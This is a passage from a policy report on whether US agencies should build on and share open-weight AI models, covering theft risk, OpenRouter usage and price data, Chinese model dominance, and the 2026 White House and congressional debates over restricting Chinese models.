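The risk of theft grows with the number of copies. If, for illustration, each copy had an independent 2 percent chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of losing at least one of n copies would be 1 − 0.98^n, or about 10 percent for five copies and 18 percent for ten. The thefts may not be independent, though, because agencies with the same weak software could all lose their copies in one attack.

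*AI-powered campaign steals 50k secrets from 400 orgs* (Cimpanu, 2026) describes a campaign that stole more than 50,000 passwords, access keys and similar secrets from over 400 organisations. It also reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, was investigating AI-assisted hacks at federal agencies. A stolen key could give an intruder access to a model's weights as easily as to any other file.

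The security agency could reduce this risk by keeping the weights on its own computers and letting other agencies send requests. It would then have most of a closed developer's controls, including the ability to monitor requests, block a compromised account and correct the model for everyone. The other agencies would lose some independence and have to send details of their networks to the host. These drawbacks are acceptable for an intrusion model, but hosting a letter sorter this way would add cost and delay while preventing very little misuse.

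## Who uses open-weight models, and the competitive risks

Some objections to open weights are economic. Cheap open-weight models could reduce the income that closed developers spend on research, leave other countries building on Chinese technology, or let foreign competitors use a government's work. The size of these risks depends partly on how many people use open-weight models and what they pay. Both are hard to find out because developers of closed models publish few usage figures to compare against, and nobody can measure how much people use open-weight models on their own computers.

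### What the best public records count

The most detailed usage records come from OpenRouter, which resells access to models from nearly every major developer. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) explains that customers pay the developer's price per token plus a small fee and can switch models by changing one line of text. OpenRouter's weekly traffic grew from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. About half of the tokens it classifies by purpose are for programming.

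OpenRouter's data exclude chatbot subscriptions, companies' direct contracts with developers, and models run on private computers. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, estimated that OpenRouter handled just under 1 percent of the market for access to models through programming interfaces. Its customers chose a service built for switching between models, so they probably use open-weight models more than other buyers do. OpenRouter, which charged a 5.5 percent fee in late 2025, also gains if companies decide they need many models instead of one. Federal agencies mostly buy through their own contracts, so OpenRouter's figures are weak evidence about federal use.

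### Why buyers paid six times as much in 2025

Nagle and Yue studied OpenRouter's traffic from May to September 2025. Open-weight models handled 21 percent of the tokens but brought in only 4 percent of the revenue, because their tokens cost about a sixth as much as those of closed models. Competition explains much of the price difference. Only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft sold access to GPT-5, while 16 companies sold access to DeepSeek-V3 and could undercut each other.

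On average, the open-weight models scored 90 percent as high as the closed models on GPQA, the science test. Brookings similarly describes Chinese models as having about 90 percent of an American model's capabilities at a fraction of the cost. But the relative difference in mistakes can be larger. If a closed model answers 85 percent of the questions correctly, a model with 90 percent of that score makes about 24 mistakes per hundred questions instead of 15.

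Nagle and Yue also simulated what would have happened if buyers had switched whenever an open-weight model was both cheaper and better on a benchmark. Average prices would have fallen by about 70 percent. That would have saved buyers $24.8 billion in a market they estimated at $35.1 billion for 2025.

This estimate is probably much too high. The simulation used one benchmark at a time, so it could replace a model chosen for long programming jobs with one that was better at science questions. It almost certainly replaced many of Anthropic's models, because Anthropic alone earned about 60 percent of the leading developers' revenue in one September week. Eastwood points out in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* that the estimate also leaves out the cost of switching. One of the researchers, Nagle, also has an interest in the result as the Linux Foundation's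 advising chief economist, and presents the savings as a lesson for the foundation's members in *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* (2025).

Nagle and Yue don't claim that the buyers were irrational. A benchmark may miss reliability or safety, a company may have written its instructions to suit one model, and an established supplier can be held responsible when things go wrong. Other buyers may not know about newer models, or may wrongly believe that an open-weight model sends their data to China even when it runs on their own servers. Nagle and Yue couldn't measure how much each reason mattered.

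*State of AI* (2026), an earlier study of OpenRouter's traffic, found that models priced 10 percent lower were used only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more. But the study compared different models, and the expensive ones were often better, so it doesn't show how buyers would respond to a cheaper model of the same quality.

### How use changed in 2026

Open-weight models' share of OpenRouter's traffic then rose sharply, according to the company's *State of AI 2026* (2026), which covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens from December 2025 to November 2026.

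| Open-weight models on OpenRouter | May to September 2025 | Early December 2025 | Late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 21% | 31% | 78% |
| Share of spending | 4% | Not given | Just over a quarter |
| Price per token, compared with closed models | About a sixth | Not given | Roughly a tenth |
| Source | Nagle and Yue | OpenRouter | OpenRouter |

The last price is calculated from the two shares above it. It includes free tokens, so the difference between paid prices is probably smaller.

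OpenRouter's explanation is that only a few laboratories had models that worked well as agents in early 2026, and that open-weight models became good enough during the year. This suggests that many buyers in 2025 had a sound reason to pay more, because open-weight models were worse at long jobs, whatever their GPQA scores. Price also matters more for agents because they reread so much text. In October, the average request from an agent contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request from a person.

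This rereading makes token share a poor measure of how much useful work open-weight models do. Spending is a better guide to what customers value, and customers still spent nearly three times as much on closed models as on open-weight ones. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had about 12 percent of OpenRouter's tokens and roughly half of the spending.

Most of the open-weight traffic also goes to cheap models rather than the best ones. In the week to 7 December, one version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed 77.8 trillion tokens, about 16 times as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*. Most of this demand therefore doesn't depend on the gap between the best open-weight model and the best closed one.

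Closed models probably have a much larger share outside OpenRouter. Menlo Ventures estimates that three providers handle about 88 percent of American companies' use, which is hard to reconcile with open-weight models' 78 percent share on OpenRouter unless the two groups of customers are very different.

### Whether closed developers lose the income that pays for research

Closed developers fund their research partly by charging for access to their models. If buyers had made every switch in Nagle and Yue's simulation, they would have saved $24.8 billion, and the companies selling closed models would have received that much less. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) lists undermining American laboratories' income as one of five explanations for China's open releases.

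Closed models' income on OpenRouter hasn't fallen so far, even though their share of tokens has. Customers' total spending grew 8.4 times between early January and late November 2026. Closed models still received nearly three-quarters of it, so their income there must have grown at least sixfold. Some of that growth came from the platform's expansion, and spending has grown more slowly than use since early October.

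Open-weight competition isn't the only cause of lower prices either. The average price of a million paid tokens fell from $0.88 to $0.14 over the same period, according to 凤凰网's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenRouter's study. Customers switching to cheaper open-weight models accounted for 28 percent of the fall, and cheaper reuse of text that a model had already processed for 33 percent.

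Fortune argues that competitive pressure falls mainly on closed models without a decisive lead, because customers will pay extra for the best model but not for an average one. If so, the performance gap protects closed developers' income, and a lasting near-tie in performance would hurt them more than the current price difference does. Sharing among agencies hardly affects this risk, since closed developers would lose at most five small contracts if, for example, five agencies shared one letter-sorting tool.

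### Whether Chinese models become the default

In *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, an analysis for the think tank CSIS, Williams (2026) warns that the U.S. strategy of leading through frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. Usage figures from OpenRouter support this concern. Seven of the ten most-used open-weight developers on the platform are Chinese, and their models process 83 percent of its open-weight tokens. In the week to 22 November, Chinese models had the largest combined traffic on OpenRouter for the 30th week in a row, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*.

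Chinese models are also a common starting point for new ones. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, reports that Hugging Face has more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen, making Qwen the largest model family on the site. Many of those models may have hardly any users, but the count shows how often developers start from Qwen.

A model can be popular without its customers depending on it. Tencent's Hy4 flash lost 65 percent of its OpenRouter traffic in one week in December, which suggests that customers who rent a model can leave easily. Switching takes longer for a company that has fine-tuned a model, because it has to retrain and test a replacement, but it can keep using the old copy in the meantime.

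The company would depend on China mainly for the next version. Moonshot AI's licence already requires large commercial hosts to negotiate, and Beijing has proposed export controls that could delay or block a release. Webster adds that people who build on Qwen might also take business to Chinese cloud companies and come to see China more favourably. These effects are plausible, but download and token counts can't measure them.

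### Whether published models help rivals

A government that publishes a model's weights can't limit their use to its own country's companies. The American companies Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which developed the coding tool Cursor, have all used Chinese models. American releases may also help Chinese developers, since Moonshot AI allegedly distilled OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

Publishing an American model still benefits American companies even if it also helps foreign rivals. American companies can use the model, and cloud companies can earn money by hosting it. A typical agency model would also give a foreign developer very little. Chinese companies already have stronger general models than anything an agency is likely to publish, and they would have no use for a model trained to sort American benefit letters.

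The risk is more serious for a model trained on data that nobody else has. If an agency spent years measuring industrial materials, for example, publishing a model trained on those measurements could save a foreign manufacturer much of that work. Sharing the model only inside government avoids this, but American manufacturers would then get no direct benefit either.

### Legal protection in exchange for open weights

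The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a way to make American open-weight models more common without banning Chinese ones. It argues that developers can't plan around American releases because companies publish them voluntarily and irregularly. The leading laboratories want protection from antitrust law when they cooperate against security threats such as distillation. Under the proposal, laboratories that used this protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models had passed independent risk evaluations.

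This is a sensible trade in principle, because the laboratories would get something they have asked for and the public would get models that many companies could host. Competition among those companies should push prices towards the cost of computing, as it has for Chinese models.

The proposal would reduce the risk of dependence on China partly by increasing the other two risks. Cheap American open-weight models could take income from closed ones, and Chinese companies could also download them. A published model is also easier to distil than one available only through a company's interface. Laboratories would therefore prefer to release models well behind their best. Models more than six months behind would add little to what Amazon has already published. The proposal's value depends heavily on how its rules define "capable", and on whether the legal protection is valuable enough for laboratories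 to accept the terms.

### The White House dispute of 2026

The Trump administration considered four measures against Chinese models in 2025, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*. The Commerce Department could have put Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would in effect have cut off American access without a licence. The department also circulated draft rules to use its supply-chain powers against Chinese open models. Security officials considered a public warning. A proposed executive order would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who worried about stifling innovation stopped all four measures.

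Proposals to restrict Chinese models returned in July 2026, after Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to lead a widely watched front-end coding leaderboard (CNAS, *Can China Keep Its AI Open?*, 2026). By then, some of the officials who had opposed restrictions had left the White House. Axios's anonymous sources considered an outright ban less likely than pressure through purchasing rules, threats of blacklisting and public criticism of companies that used Chinese models.

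David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". On 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter defending open weights. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) examined what the companies involved stood to gain.

| Company | Position | Business interest |
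|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Promoted the letter | Sells chips to anyone who runs open-weight models |
| Replit | Signed | Builds products on other companies' models and wants lower prices |
| OpenAI | Signed | May want to keep the government from deciding which models companies can offer |
| Anthropic | Did not sign, but opposed a ban | Sells closed models that compete with Chinese ones |

Meta, Microsoft and Perplexity also signed the letter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded a few days later that a ban would be protectionist and ineffective. He preferred limits on chip exports, action against distillation and stronger safety testing of all models, open and closed. He also rejected the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. The evidence supports him on that point, since Z.ai published GLM-5.3 before many users could have installed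 fixes for the flaws that better models had found.

Sacks's accusation doesn't fit the public positions of OpenAI and Anthropic, which both opposed a ban, but it has some basis. One of Axios's sources said leading laboratories or their allies brought the administration a new idea for banning open-source models every three to five months. Anthropic may have sincere safety reasons for the measures it prefers, but they would also hold back its Chinese competitors.

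In August the administration softened its position considerably. Its new framework lets developers voluntarily submit closed models for government review before release and explicitly leaves open models unrestricted after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. Kyle Chan of Brookings thought the administration feared a closed oligopoly more than Chinese competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, thought the exemption for open models could help Chinese developers. The exemption probably changed little for them directly, because Moonshot AI was unlikely to volunteer for an American review. The administration could still restrict Chinese models through purchasing rules or the Entity List.

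### The House chairmen's report

On 20 November 2026 two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. They made 12 recommendations, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). One would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Others call for an American open-weight programme and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the AI components inside a product.

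In a foreword published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the chairmen compare Chinese AI to Huawei's telephone equipment. Congress heard warnings about Huawei in 2012, but small carriers kept buying its equipment because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen expect AI models to be harder to trace, since anyone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and put it into another product without disclosing its origin.

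The point about tracing is strong and applies directly to a model that passes from agency to agency. The comparison with Huawei is weaker on the difficulty of replacement. The chairmen themselves estimate that an adapted model can take months to replace, whereas the telephone equipment took years. They also consulted American frontier developers, which compete with the Chinese companies, and relied partly on classified briefings that outsiders can't check.

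In April 2025 the House committee on China had already suggested barring federal agencies and contractors from buying Chinese AI models, according to Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China’s DeepSeek AI Is a ‘Profound Threat’*. Such a limit on government use would take a new law or action by the administration, because the chairmen can't impose it themselves.

The chairmen also asked President Trump to give American open-weight developers access to federal computers and to direct agencies to use their models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. Two days earlier, Reuters had reported that the administration was considering the milder step of requiring American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models. The administration wanted to discourage the use of Chinese models without angering industry or Beijing, and Trump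 had just held friendly talks with President Xi. A disclosure rule therefore looked more likely in the short term than a general ban, though the government could restrict its own purchases separately.

### What an agency can build on

In early December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models, and the best American one was about six months behind. Agencies therefore face a difficult choice, because the strongest models they could adapt and share are the Chinese ones, which Congress is most likely to restrict.

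| Starting point | Lag, December 2026 | What the agency could share | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese) | About 3 months | Adapted weights and code, if the licence allows | The agency might have to replace it |
| Amazon's Ergo (American) | About 6 months | Adapted weights and code, if the licence allows | Weaker on long or difficult work |
| A smaller American model, such as Meta's Muse Glimmer | More than 6 months | Adapted weights and code, if the licence allows | Weaker still, though cheaper to run |
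| A closed American model | None, for the best | Code, instructions and test results | The agency has no weights to share |

Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, if the best closed model could handle tasks that take a person 12 hours, a model three months behind could handle tasks of roughly 8 hours, and one six months behind could handle tasks of roughly 6. The real differences may be larger on unfamiliar work.

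For sorting letters, the benefits agency would lose very little by choosing an American model. It could test Ergo and a smaller model, then use the cheaper of the two if both are accurate enough. Other options include Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, whose free version was among the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in early December, and Inkling, from Thinking Machines.

Sharing strengthens the case for an American model. Suppose the benefits agency built its sorter on Kimi, five other agencies copied it, and the government then banned Chinese models. Under the earlier illustrative figures, rebuilding the sorter would cost up to $300,000, and testing the replacement would cost the other five agencies $60,000 each. The total would be up to $600,000, so a 30 percent chance of a ban would mean an expected cost of up to $180,000. Kimi's three months of extra progress is unlikely to be worth that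 much for sorting letters.

The choice is harder for an agency that needs a model to search large programs for security flaws. A closed model would do the job best, but the agency could share only the surrounding code and the results with other agencies, and the provider's filters might block some requests. A Chinese model on isolated computers would avoid both problems and could be worth the risk if the agency limited what the model could do and checked its findings. Other agencies should know the model's origin before they copy it, because fine-tuning and renaming a Chinese model doesn't change where it came from or remove any backdoor.

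As Smalley describes it, the chairmen's proposed ban concerns federal contract work, so it might not cover an agency whose own staff downloaded and adapted a model. But contractors write much of the government's custom code, and many agencies would need their help to adapt a model.

An agency that keeps its labelled examples, training code and tests can switch to a new American model when a better one appears or the rules change. Shortening a six-month review to three months would also offset the entire gap between the best Chinese and American open-weight models.
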